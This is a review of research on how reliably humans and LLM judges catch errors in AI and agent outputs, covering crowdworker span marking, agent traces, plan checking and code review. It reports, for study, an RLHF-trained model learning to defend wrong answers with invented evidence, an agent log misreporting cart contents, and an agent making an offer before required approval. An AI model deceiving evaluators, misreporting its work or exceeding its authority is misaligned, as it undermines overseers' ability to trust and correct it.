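Experts with enough time do well on clear requirements. For *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (Kamoi, Das and colleagues, 2024), 14 faculty members and graduate students labelled 900 single responses from GPT-4 and Llama 2, spending about six minutes on each. To check the labels, the researchers had experts judge 210 of the responses and compared their verdicts with the labels. The average F1 score was 95.7 out of 100. F1 combines precision P and hit rate H as 2PH/(P + H), so it is high only if both are. Most of the responses were faulty, so somebody who flagged everything would still have scored about 77 on GPT-4's responses and 89 on Llama 2's.

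In one of the three tasks, the model had to write a mathematics problem, with a solution, that met two to four requirements, such as including a certain phrase or using only whole numbers. The experts raised no false alarms on GPT-4's problems, but they caught only 81.8% of the faulty ones, missing about 4 of 22. They caught 96.7% of the faulty problems by Llama 2, the weaker model. The samples are small and include faulty reasoning as well as broken requirements, but they suggest that even experts miss a larger share of errors from a better model.

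Agreement between annotators can be very high when each verdict concerns a single constraint. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang et al., 2026) asked two experts whether each of 250 responses complied with one constraint, such as keeping to a given tone or supporting every claim. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.94, and an LLM judge's agreement with them was 0.82 and 0.83. The paper doesn't specify whether these figures are corrected for chance agreement, which would be high here because the models complied with most of these constraints nearly every time.

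Agents that follow a written policy are much harder to judge. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) used tau2-bench, in which agents serve simulated airline and shop customers under a policy that sets out which changes to orders and bookings they may make, and under what conditions. Im and a colleague who works as a product manager for AI services independently judged 120 conversations, with access to the policy, the full conversation and a record of every database change. They agreed on whether the agent had handled the request correctly in 84% of the conversations, but agreed on whether it had complied with the policy in only 65%.

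The two annotators then met to clarify the standard, and decided that an agent had complied if it corrected its own misstep before the end. When they judged compliance again, agreement rose to 74%, but kappa stayed at about 0.31 because both now judged most of the conversations compliant, which raised the agreement expected by chance. In the first round, they had disagreed on 42 of the 120 conversations. If each conversation had one right answer, the average annotator was wrong about at least 21. Both annotators were informed and had the rules in front of them, so a crowdworker with a few minutes would probably do worse, although Im did not test any.

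Violations are hard to detect partly because a policy's rules apply only under certain conditions. To check whether an agent was allowed to cancel a booking, for example, a person first has to work out which rules apply to that fare on that date. Im recommends turning each clause of the policy into a separate check on the events in the trace.

An LLM judge caught more violations when it was given the policy, but it also raised many false alarms. In 11 of the 120 conversations, the agent made a change that it should not have made. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest judge in the study, passed 6 of these without the policy. With the policy, it caught all 11 but also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that the annotators considered correct in every respect. The length of the policy may explain this, because each rule is another chance for a false alarm, but Im did not test this explanation.

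Sometimes no plan can meet all the constraints, and an agent that says so should be marked correct. In *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025), three annotators judged whether travel requests were solvable, and their majority vote matched the reference label in 97 of 100 cases. These were easy cases, however, because the researchers had kept only requests on which three models agreed and had removed the ambiguous ones.

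### What to leave to code

Programs can make some of these checks. If the agent delivers the Lisbon plan in a fixed format, a program can add up the prices, compare the dates, count the sights and measure the free time without skipping a constraint. *Trip+* (2026) uses programs to check costs, timing and whether venues are available, and *WorldTravel* (2026) gives each constraint a function that returns 1 if the plan satisfies it and 0 if not. But *Trip+* runs in a closed environment with known venues and prices. On the open web, a person may still have to check whether a museum opens on Monday.

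A program also catches only errors in what its author thought to compare. Im's simplest check compared whether the task called for a change to the database with whether the agent made one. It caught all 11 forbidden changes. Over the whole sample, it caught 24 of the 53 conversations in which the agent made the wrong decision about changing data, and wrongly failed 6 of the 67 in which the decision was right. In 25 of the 29 it missed, the task called for a change and the agent made one, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time.

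Some code for checking constraints is also more lenient than the constraints' wording. Purpura and colleagues used programs to check rules about format, vocabulary and sentence length, and an LLM judge to check rules about meaning. The programs scored how far a response complied, and a score of one half or more counted as full compliance. Under Qin and colleagues' guidelines, Mechanical Turk workers would have had to answer "no" for many of the responses that passed this way.

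That leaves people to judge questions such as whether a covered market counts as an indoor alternative. Annotators for *DeepTravel* (2025) assessed whether a schedule was too ambitious and whether its connections were realistic. For *TREK* (2026), ten doctoral-level researchers and five people from the travel industry rated whether a traveller could follow each reference plan as written, while scripts checked labels and format. *TREK* leaves human ratings of the agents' own plans to future work.

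Experience doesn't guarantee agreement on such questions. In *TripScore* (2025), 203 travel specialists, each with at least two years' experience, compared pairs of plans made by language models. Two specialists judging the same pair agreed about 72% of the time, and all three who judged a pair agreed 59% of the time. If they had to choose one plan or the other, random guessing would have produced agreement rates of 50% and 25%.

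A plan can also meet its constraints and still be bad. In *AdaPlanBench* (2026), agents plan household tasks and discover constraints as they go. More than 90% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's plans respected the constraints, according to LLM judges, but fewer than 45% of its final answers succeeded. When the researchers told models what was weak about a failed plan and let them revise it, success rose by about 10%, but the share of plans that respected the constraints fell by roughly 20% to 40%. So if an agent revises the Lisbon plan to cut its cost, a checker has to check all eight constraints again.

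## Checking claims against a source

A summary can meet every constraint in the request and still contain claims that its source does not support. To find these claims, a checker compares the text with its source, which may be a hotel's description, a news article, a table of weather data or, for an agent's research report, the web pages it cites. This comparison shows whether the source supports a claim, but not whether the claim is true, because the source may be wrong or out of date.

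### Marking the faulty words

In span marking, the method used in the SCARECROW study, checkers highlight each error and assign it to a category. Suppose a hotel's description lists an outdoor pool that is open from June to August and a beach that is a 40-minute walk away. A summary of the description reads: "Swim in the outdoor pool at Christmas, park for free and stroll to the beach." "At Christmas" contradicts the description. "Park for free" is unsupported, because the description does not mention parking. "Stroll to the beach" is arguably misleading, since few guests would expect a stroll to take 40 minutes.

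A checker can confirm a claim by finding one passage that supports it, but has to go through the whole source to establish that a claim has no support, because a supporting passage could be anywhere. Until then, the checker can't tell whether the claim is unsupported or the passage just hasn't turned up yet.

Scoring the marks is also harder than scoring pass-or-fail verdicts, because two checkers can mark different numbers of spans, of different lengths. Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Span Annotators*, therefore measure overlap. Precision is the share of each worker mark's characters that lie inside a reference mark, averaged over the worker's marks. The hit rate for errors is the share of each reference mark's characters that the worker marked, averaged over the reference marks. F1 combines the two. If a worker highlights "in the outdoor pool at Christmas" and the reference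 mark covers only "at Christmas", precision is 12/32 (38%), the hit rate is 100% and F1 is 0.55, a mediocre score even though the worker found the right error. A stricter version counts overlap only if the error category matches too.

Checkers cannot highlight words that are absent, so Kasner and colleagues recommend adding another method when omissions matter.

A simpler alternative is to list the sentences and ask for a verdict on each. For *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026), two annotators compared 269 sentences from AI browsers' news summaries with the original articles and labelled each one supported, contradicted or unverifiable. They agreed on 87% of the sentences, with a kappa of 0.67.

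### Hotel summaries

*Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025) tested span marking on "highlights", short lines in which a language model presents a hotel's attractions. These were single model responses, not the work of agents. The 124 Prolific workers were all native English speakers from the UK or the US with approval rates above 90%. Each worker compared eight highlights with the hotels' descriptions and marked anything incorrect, misleading or non-checkable (absent from the description). Two workers checked each of the 496 pairs of description and highlight.

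As precautions, the researchers ran three pilot studies, encouraged workers to use the browser's search function, and gave each worker two attention checks. One check included the false claim that a hotel in Dubai had views across the Hudson River. Workers earned £8 an hour, plus a bonus of £4.60 an hour if they passed both checks. The marks cost almost £800, including the pilots.

Only 24% of the workers passed. The marks of those who failed apparently stayed in the results, since the 124 workers, judging eight pairs each, would give exactly two verdicts on each of the 496 pairs. The workers marked 58% of the highlights as free of errors, 20% as containing something non-checkable, 19% something misleading and 7% something incorrect.

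Experts on the subject then reviewed 60 of the marked spans, 20 from each category, and found no real error in 32 of them. They thought 13 of the other 28 were unlikely to make a customer complain, and another 13 were likely to cause a complaint at most. They considered only two serious enough to risk damaging the company's reputation or prompting a claim for compensation.

Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers marked information as an error when they could not quickly find it in the description. False marks were more common among workers with the longer descriptions, which supports this explanation. These workers' marks also overlapped slightly more with each other (an F1 of 0.34, ignoring categories, against 0.28 for the shorter descriptions), perhaps because the workers failed to find the same facts.

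Flagging correct text inflates the measured error rate, which is the opposite of the effect of missing errors. Workers marked errors in 42% of the highlights. If each of these highlights had one mark, and 28 of every 60 marks were right, about 20% of all highlights would contain errors, plus any faulty ones that the workers overlooked. The experts reviewed only marked spans, so the study does not show how many errors the workers overlooked.

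Schmidtová and colleagues conclude that crowdworkers are unsuited to tasks with long inputs and potentially subjective judgments. Span marking may have been part of the difficulty. The paper also uses an older set of 120 highlights, for which 30 evaluators had judged each highlight as a whole. After the researchers removed everyone who had missed one very prominent fabrication, 19 to 22 evaluators remained for each highlight. If evaluators had passed a second, independent check at the same rate, between 40% and 54% would have passed both, well above 24%. But the evaluators and the checks were different, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of span marking.

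### Workers who passed a test first

Kasner and colleagues selected their workers much more strictly. The texts were summaries of weather forecasts, phone specifications and football matches, about five sentences long, each written by a single model from structured data. Candidates on Prolific needed English as a first language, more than 100 submissions and an approval rate above 99%. After a tutorial, they marked errors in five texts that the researchers had already marked. Of the 230 people who took the test, 50 (21.7%) scored an F1 above 0.5, and 45 of them went on to the main task.

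The pass mark, an F1 of 0.5, was high: when the researchers marked 12 texts themselves, their average F1 with each other was only 0.444. Some of the 180 candidates who failed may therefore have been competent checkers who drew the boundaries of their marks differently.

The qualified workers marked errors in 1,200 texts, spending about two minutes on each. The researchers then reviewed 108 of the workers' marks and 108 marks that six language models had made on the same kind of text.

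| Reviewers' verdict on the mark | Workers | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 49 | 52 |
| Partially correct | 4 | 14 |
| Real problem, wrong category | 17 | 13 |
| Incorrect | 31 | 26 |
| Undecidable | 7 | 3 |

The paper reports that 45.3% of the human marks and 49.5% of the model marks were correct, but the model figure also includes a second task, finding propaganda techniques in news articles. On the summaries alone, 52 of the models' 108 marks (48%) were correct. That is about three more than they would have got right at the human rate, which is too small a difference to show that either group was better.

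A developer who only wants to know whether a text is faulty may not need the error's category. If the category is ignored, 70 of the workers' 108 marks (65%) pointed at least partly to a real problem, and 31 (29%) were plainly wrong, compared with 32 of 60 (53%) in the hotel study. The selection of workers may explain the difference, but so may the instructions, which told workers to skip anything they were unsure about and to ignore subjective statements, or the source, which was a compact set of data rather than a long description.

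Skipping doubtful cases reduces false marks but can increase misses. The review did not measure misses directly, but among the model marks that reviewers judged correct, an average of only 51% of each mark's text overlapped with a human mark of any category. People had therefore probably overlooked many of these errors, although part of the gap may come from marks of different lengths. The figure appears to include the propaganda task, where experts did the marking. The review itself is also uncertain, because seven of the researchers split the marks and only one judged each.

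Asking checkers how sure they are, instead of telling them to skip doubtful claims, lets researchers see which claims are doubtful. For *VeriTrail* (2025), Upwork freelancers took a screening test of 42 claims, then labelled whole claims against a set of articles. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.68 on the 56% of claims where nobody reported uncertainty and 0.38 on the rest. The researchers attributed some disagreements to mistakes and others to reasonable differences in how people read the claim or the evidence.

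### Confident answers

The wording of a claim can also affect whether a checker doubts it. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested this with single responses from five models, which were asked to summarise news articles, describe products or explain how to do something. Hidden instructions told the models to answer cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or assertively, as if very knowledgeable, while others varied the complexity of the language. Prolific workers with perfect approval records then answered yes-or-no questions about each response, including whether it misrepresented information in the request, which for a summary included the article. They were also asked whether it contained factual errors, which they were to check on Wikipedia or Google.

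The instructions might have changed the real number of errors as well as the tone, so the three researchers labelled 300 of the 1,500 responses themselves.

| Tone | Misrepresents the request: workers | Misrepresents the request: researchers | Factual error: workers | Factual error: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 8.5% | 14.6% | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 5.0% | 15.2% | 4.3% | 20.3% |
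| Assertive | 2.6% | 19.3% | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive responses, where the workers found the fewest. The workers' figures are shares of all responses flagged, which limit how many of the faulty responses they could have caught. If 24.6% of the assertive responses contained a factual error and workers flagged 2.2%, they caught at most 9% of the faulty ones, even if every flag was right. The same calculation gives at most 21% for responses written with no instruction on tone and at most 57% for the cautious responses.

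These limits are rough. The researchers labelled only about 60 responses per style, so a few different verdicts would change the limits noticeably, and they knew what they were testing. They also combined the workers' verdicts by taking the most common answer, so an error that only one worker noticed usually did not count. These weaknesses don't explain why workers flagged three times as many factual errors in cautious responses as in assertive ones.

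Inattention doesn't explain the misses well either. In an earlier round of the study, some of the responses belonged to a different prompt, and workers rated these lower than the genuine response more than 97% of the time. Workers also reported more factual errors in the mismatched responses, although their instructions were to judge the facts regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that workers' overall impression of a response influences their answer to each question. That would lead workers to miss errors in responses they like and to report nonexistent ones in responses they dislike.

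In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared a small model before and after training that rewarded answers people were likely to approve. They recruited 35 people on Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. Each person saw a question about a passage, two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it. Participants had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one.

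The training barely changed how often the model was right, but it made the wrong answers more convincing. When the reward was based on judgments of similar arguments, evaluators accepted 65.1% of wrong answers, up from 41.0% before training. When it was based on general chatbot preferences, they accepted 70.2%, up from 46.7%. The model had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

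The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which is more than most people can read in three minutes, so the evaluators had to search the source instead of reading it all. The hotel workers seem to have flagged claims they couldn't find, whereas these evaluators often accepted claims they had no time to verify, perhaps because the argument appeared to supply the missing evidence.

References can give the same reassurance. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three academic researchers rated answers from four chatbots. One chatbot described a summit in Brussels that had never taken place, and cited credible pages about topics such a summit might have covered. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on fluency and structure, and accepted wrong answers that were well-formed. The study had only three evaluators, so it illustrates the problem but does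 not measure how common it is.

### Research reports written by agents

An agent's research report is harder to check than a summary, because the evidence may be spread over dozens of web pages and some claims have no citation. The people who checked such reports in the studies below were students, professionals or specialists, not crowdworkers.

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, had four graduate students check 50 sentences from Nvidia's AI-Q, a system in which several agents search the web, take notes and write a report. The students saw each sentence in context, along with the material the agent had worked from. They decided whether the sentence needed a citation and, if so, whether it had one of four faults: the material did not support it, it relied on uncited material, it lacked a citation, or its citations were incomplete. After an orientation session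 and practice tasks, two students labelled each sentence and a third settled disagreements. The students' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.71. The final labels matched those of the researchers' automatic method for 76% of the sentences.

Workers took about ten minutes to check each sentence and were paid $35 an hour. At that pace, one person would need almost 17 hours to check a 100-sentence report.

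The students could separate invented claims from badly cited ones because they had the agent's material. According to the automatic method, about 31% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports were claims that the material did not support, and the rest were citation mistakes. A crowdworker who sees only the report and its links often cannot tell an unsupported claim from a citation mistake, because in either case the linked page may not contain the claim.

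Other annotators have worked much faster. For *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), two professional annotators with fact-checking experience read 20 full traces and then judged about 8,800 separate actions and claims. Each judgment took 10 to 20 seconds, so one pass took 25 to 50 hours. The annotators' kappa was 0.83, higher than the students'.

*Mind2Web 2* (2025) offers some evidence on how often a well-informed person makes mistakes. In this benchmark, agents search the web and return answers with citations. An automatic judge breaks each task into many small checks, such as whether the stated price of a product is right and whether the cited page confirms it. To test the judge, a human evaluator who knew the criteria well, but had not helped build it, made 720 of these checks on 30 answers. The evaluator and the judge disagreed on 35 checks. A developer of the judge re-examined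 these and discussed them with the evaluator, and 27 proved to be the evaluator's mistakes.

The judge made the error in seven of the other eight cases. Three of its verdicts were too strict or too lenient, and in four cases it did not have access to text inside collapsed sections of a web page. In the last case, two cited sources gave different years, 2016 and 2017, and the evaluator relied on the wrong one.

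The evaluator was therefore wrong on at least 3.75% of the checks. The real figure may be higher, because the evaluator and the judge may both have been wrong on some of the 685 checks where they agreed, and nobody re-examined those. Each answer had 24 checks on average. If mistakes were independent, an evaluator with this error rate would make at least one mistake in about 60% of answers, although not every mistake would change the overall verdict.

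Specialists did much worse when researchers planted errors in reports. For *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited PhD-level experts to check claims in agent-written reports against the wider scientific literature. Each expert had published in the field and chose the three reports they felt most confident about. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers, and the experts knew that their full pay depended on such tests. Four out of five test claims contained a planted error, such as a misattributed citation, a reversed cause or a missing qualification.

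The experts judged 60.8% of the test claims correctly. Somebody who rejected every claim would have scored 80%, so the experts' main problem was accepting false claims. They missed at least 24% of the seeded errors, if any verdict other than "supported" counts as catching an error. That share would be about 49% if they raised no false alarms. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% over four rounds in which they reviewed verdicts and evidence from AI checkers.

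## Checking an agent's plan, actions and result

An agent that buys, books or changes something can make mistakes in its plan, its actions or its final report. An early mistake can also affect every later step, so that the trace looks consistent even though the result is wrong.

### What a long run can hide

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, report three small studies from Microsoft Research of Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser and can also run code. Its trace contains the plan, a description of every action, summaries and screenshots. In the first study, 12 employees of a large technology firm, all familiar with agents, gave it three tasks at once. They could edit the plan, take over the browser or try again. Leaving out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems, the results were:

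- Adding a Hawaiian pizza to an online cart: 1 of 9 attempts ended wrong.
- Saving all of a recipe site's tuna appetisers to a file: 5 of 10 ended wrong.
- Calculating what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium: 10 of 12 ended wrong.

These figures are not miss rates, because some participants noticed an error but could not correct it or did not mind it. The cases still show why long runs are hard to check.

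The main problem in the aquarium task was hidden assumptions. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated one. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, which affects the price. Two people noticed that, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Such an assumption is harmless if it is true of the user, but if it is false, the final figure looks just as plausible. People who notice an assumption may still disagree about the right answer. Three participants saw that the aquarium's prices changed from day to day, but one wanted to use the average price, another the highest price and the third the weekend price.

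An agent's report can differ from its actions. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the log, which listed three items as added to the cart, but the cart contained only two.

In the recipe task, the agent usually went wrong by not scrolling down to a section of appetisers whose heading was already on the screen. A trace records what the agent did, so a checker has to think of what the agent should have read but didn't to catch this error.

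The trace or the website may contain the answers to all three problems, but few people will look for them. Nine of the 12 participants found the trace wordy, repetitive or hard to divide into meaningful steps. Several looked mainly at the final answer. One noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but trusted it anyway.

### Checking the plan before the agent acts

A plan is much shorter than a trace, so people would save time if they could catch errors in the plan. He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) tested this with crowdworkers in *Plan-Then-Execute*. They recruited 347 people on Prolific, aged 18 to 50 and proficient in English, with at least 40 earlier submissions and an approval rate above 90%. They excluded anyone who failed an attention check and four people who had produced more than three low-quality plans, which left 248. Dropping those four probably made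 the effect of human editing look slightly better than it was. Workers earned £8.10 an hour, plus £0.05 for every high-quality plan and every correct result.

The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023. It wrote a step-by-step plan and then turned each main step into one action in a simulated environment, so no real money moved. About half the workers could add, delete, split or rewrite steps of the plan, while the others had to accept it. Separately, about half could approve, correct or replace each action, while the others only saw the outcome. This made four groups of 60 to 64 people, who all did the same six tasks in random order.

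He et al. chose the tasks so that three of the agent's plans were faulty and three were sound. They scored each plan from 1 to 5, where 5 meant it covered every requirement in full detail. Workers said whether they trusted that each plan could lead to a correct outcome.

| Task | Plan score, unedited | Plan score after editing | Workers who distrusted the unedited plan | Correct results, agent alone | Correct results, worker could change plan and actions |
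|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency transactions | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 11–20% | 0% | 13% |
| Credit card payment | 3.0 | 2.9 | 11–21% | 78% | 75% |
| Television repair booking | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 3–10% | 44% | 52% |
| Weekday alarm | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 3–6% | 95% | 82% |
| Return flight | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 13–16% | 98% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 19% | 6% | 22% |

On average, workers who could not edit the plans distrusted 13% of the faulty plans and 13% of the sound ones. If distrust counts as flagging a fault, their hit rate equals their false-alarm rate and d′ is zero, which means their trust did not distinguish faulty plans from sound ones.

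Trust is a rough measure of error detection, though, because nobody had asked the workers to look for faults. The scoring was also strict, since it counted trust as mistaken whenever a plan scored below 5. It was reasonable to trust the faulty credit card plan, for example, because the agent still turned it into a correct result 78% of the time.

The currency task is a fairer test, because the agent never succeeded with its original plan. The plan put both transactions into one step, but the agent performed only one action per step, so it skipped a transaction. The tutorial had explained this rule, yet only 11% and 20% of the workers in the two groups distrusted the plan. After the agent acted, 48% and 44% distrusted the outcome. Workers evidently noticed the missing transaction more easily than the planning error that caused it, but more than half still trusted the result.

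### Editing plans and approving actions

Of the 121 workers who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. The faulty currency plan improved slightly, but the television plan and all three correct plans got worse. On the alarm task, the share of correct results fell from 95% to 75% among workers who could change only the plan. Editing a correct plan is a kind of false alarm that can also damage the work.

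Control over the agent's actions helped most with the trip to Japan, where the plan was sound but the agent usually selected an itinerary that did not match the request. The agent succeeded 6% of the time alone and 22% to 23% of the time when workers could reject its choice, so more than three-quarters of these workers still ended with a wrong result. In the currency task, workers who could change only the actions could not add the missing step, so some may have noticed the fault even though none succeeded.

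Across the six tasks, between 47% and 56% of results were correct in each group, and the groups did not differ significantly. Workers' trust in the execution matched its outcome about 65% of the time, whether or not they could intervene. Those who could intervene reported more effort and less confidence.

Even a plan with a perfect score of 5 was weak evidence of a correct result. Of the 717 runs with such a plan, 235 ended with a wrong result, nearly always because the agent filled in a wrong detail or failed to produce a usable action.

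Current agents are far more capable than GPT-3.5-turbo, so the experiment's success rates are out of date. The results on trust are probably less outdated, because they depend on how people read a tidy list of steps. Newer agents write plans at least as tidy, and their remaining faults are likely to be less obvious than a missing transaction.

### Making the trace easier to check

After the first Magentic-UI study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three shorter displays. *Flowchart* showed the agent's main actions as linked boxes. *Citation* explained the answer in a paragraph whose phrases linked to screenshots. *Specification* listed the task's requirements, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, and then the agent's assumptions. Participants could also always open the full trace.

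Twelve employees, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, judged nine finished question-answering tasks, three with each display. Two of the three answers shown with each display were wrong.

| Display | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
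| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

Each display had its own tasks, so some of the difference may come from how hard the errors were to find. The researchers also accepted "insufficient information" as a correct verdict for some tasks. However, the participants' explanations support the ranking. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process seemed logical or was what they would have done. A flowchart encourages this reasoning because it shows, for example, that the agent visited a staff directory, but not whether it read the right line.

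With *Specification*, some participants could not connect the list to what the agent had done, and they went back to the full trace more often than with the other displays. For their final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues therefore linked every requirement and assumption to the relevant text and screenshots. They also used different symbols for requirements that the agent had met, contradicted or found no information about.

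Twelve new employees each judged eight answers, four with the original display and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely. The effect sizes below are Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in units of their standard deviation, corrected for small samples.

| Measure | Original display | New display | g (95% interval) |
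|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken when an error was found | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when an error was missed (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The speed gain covers only the errors that participants found, and its interval includes zero. The published averages for accuracy, time and confidence imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from a drop in false alarms, from 2 of 24 right answers to none.

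Confidence became misleading with the new display, as participants were more confident when they missed an error (4.8) than when they caught one (4.2). The ticks may explain this. The researchers wrote the requirement lists by hand and followed the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still received a tick. The display thus gave participants an answer for each requirement, whereas separate questions about each constraint make checkers look for one.

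A better trace would therefore separate the agent's account from evidence of what happened. For the pizza order, it could show the final contents of the cart beside the agent's claim. The participant in that case already had the browser view but relied on the log. None of the three studies tested whether showing the claim and the evidence side by side would help.

### Code that passes its tests

Automatic tests provide evidence independent of the agent's own account, but they cover only what their author thought to test. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how people check code that has passed such tests. Their 36 laboratory participants had at least basic Python skills; 6 called themselves beginners, 23 intermediate and 7 advanced. Each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed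 the tests in two, and had a silent defect in two, meaning that it passed the tests but broke a requirement. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functionality.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). They recognised it in four more but could not fix it, so they detected it in about 45% of tasks overall. The tasks varied widely in difficulty. Nine of 12 people fixed billing code that ignored refunds, but only one of 12 fixed a timetable that wrongly merged back-to-back classes.

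In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did some checking beyond the required tests, but in 23 of these the extra check was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. Forty checks addressed a specific risk in the task, and 35 of those produced evidence that could expose the defect. In five cases, the participant had the evidence but did not recognise what it meant.

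In the billing task, the code treated a refund like a cancelled charge and ignored it. Testing only a cancelled charge would not reveal the mistake, because the code handled those correctly. A checker would have to test an approved charge followed by an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero but left the full charge, or find the mistake by reading the code.

Participants' confidence was again a poor indicator of whether they had missed a defect. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 misses with valid ratings (79%). Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more useful, averaging 4.1 when they fixed the defect and 3.5 when they did not. These ratings were useful mainly for comparing tasks done by the same person, because people who generally rated themselves as thorough did not check more than others.

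Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they did not. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the comparison does not show that five more minutes of checking would have caught the other defects. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although the beginner and advanced groups were small. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

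After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. They fixed 28% of the silent defects before this feedback and 51% after it. They did not check more often afterwards, but more of their checks addressed the right risk, and they interpreted the results better. Practice may explain some of this improvement, since there was no control group without feedback.

A visible failure may also have made people more alert for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when one correct task came between the two. The second figure comes from six people, and one more success would have doubled it. The tasks in the two sequences also differed, although the gap remained when Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for difficulty. Overall, participants did about equally well on silent defects before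 a visible failure (39%) and after one (40%), so any lasting benefit must have been small.

### When the checker approves of the error

It is harder to agree that an agent has made a mistake when it exceeds its authority than when a refund disappears, which most programmers will recognise as a fault in the code. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a simulated day in an office job, with language models playing their colleagues. In one task, the agent schedules television programmes, and a network broadcast displaces an advertiser's show. The agent may not offer the advertiser a new slot until the sales manager agrees in writing. In two of its three attempts, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra made the offer before the manager had agreed, although its emails were clear and the rest of its work was correct.

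The benchmark has 566 specific checks of this kind. To find out what a checker notices without them, Barres and colleagues had five language models read the full transcripts of 446 runs, three times each, and judge whether the agent had handled the day well. The models also had the files the agent started with. The reference labels came from another model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which was given the checks.

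| LLM judge | Failed runs it rejected (hit rate) | Successful runs it rejected (false-alarm rate) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra 6.2 | 69% | 30% | 1.0 |
| Opus 5.5 | 38% | 13% | 0.8 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 30% | 5% | 1.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 30% | 14% | 0.6 |
| Fable 5.2 | 22% | 3% | 1.1 |

Astra caught about three times as many failed runs as Fable, but it was no better at telling failed runs from successful ones. It was more likely to reject any run, including a successful one.

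Barres and colleagues then examined what the judges had written about lapses, which are failed checks in runs that a judge had approved. Among checks that human reviewers had consistently rated as fair, the judges did not mention the lapse in 47% of cases, described what the agent had done and called it acceptable or right in 39%, and named the lapse as a problem but let it pass in 14%. These shares exclude failed runs that the judges rejected, so they are not hit rates. Opus 5.5 sorted the explanations, including its own, and Astra 6.2, another of the five judges, agreed with 86% of its labels in a sample of 554.

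Closer reading might help with lapses that a judge never mentioned, but not when the judge saw the act and approved of it. In the television task, the judges approved the two faulty runs on all 30 readings, and 19 of their explanations described and defended the early offer. The files included the advertiser's contract, which showed that the offer needed approval, but nothing directed the judges to it. When Astra was given the checks and graded other runs of the same 30 tasks, its verdicts matched the reference judge's in 178 of 180 cases.

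People find these runs difficult to judge even with the checks. Pairs of reviewers, working independently on earlier runs, agreed on 90% of individual checks but only 74% of whole runs. If each run had one right verdict, the average reviewer was wrong on at least 13% of runs.

### What should carry over to crowdworkers

Only He and colleagues tested crowdworkers, and they measured trust rather than error detection. The other studies used technology employees, programmers and language models, so none provides an error-detection rate that a developer could apply to crowdworkers.

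Crowdworkers would probably catch fewer errors than the employees and programmers did. In the final Magentic-UI study, the employees spent about four minutes on each answer, supervised by a researcher, and many redid the task themselves. The Prolific workers in Anupam and colleagues' follow-up took less than a minute to compare two agents. For code, the results by skill level suggest that most crowdworkers would do badly unless the developer selected programmers. Inexperience with agents may matter less, because it made no difference to the programmers, and in He and colleagues' experiment the workers with more experience of automatic assistants were slightly worse at judging whether the agent had succeeded.

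False-alarm rates are harder to predict. The employees rejected almost no correct answers, but the crowdworkers who checked hotel summaries often marked correct text as wrong. A long trace could also lead people to mark correct steps as wrong.

The finding most likely to apply to crowdworkers is that confidence is not a reliable sign that a verdict is correct. It held for both employees and programmers, whose tasks had little in common. A developer who gives more weight to confident crowdworkers could therefore favour those who missed the error. The visible-failure effect was observed in too few people to support a similar recommendation.

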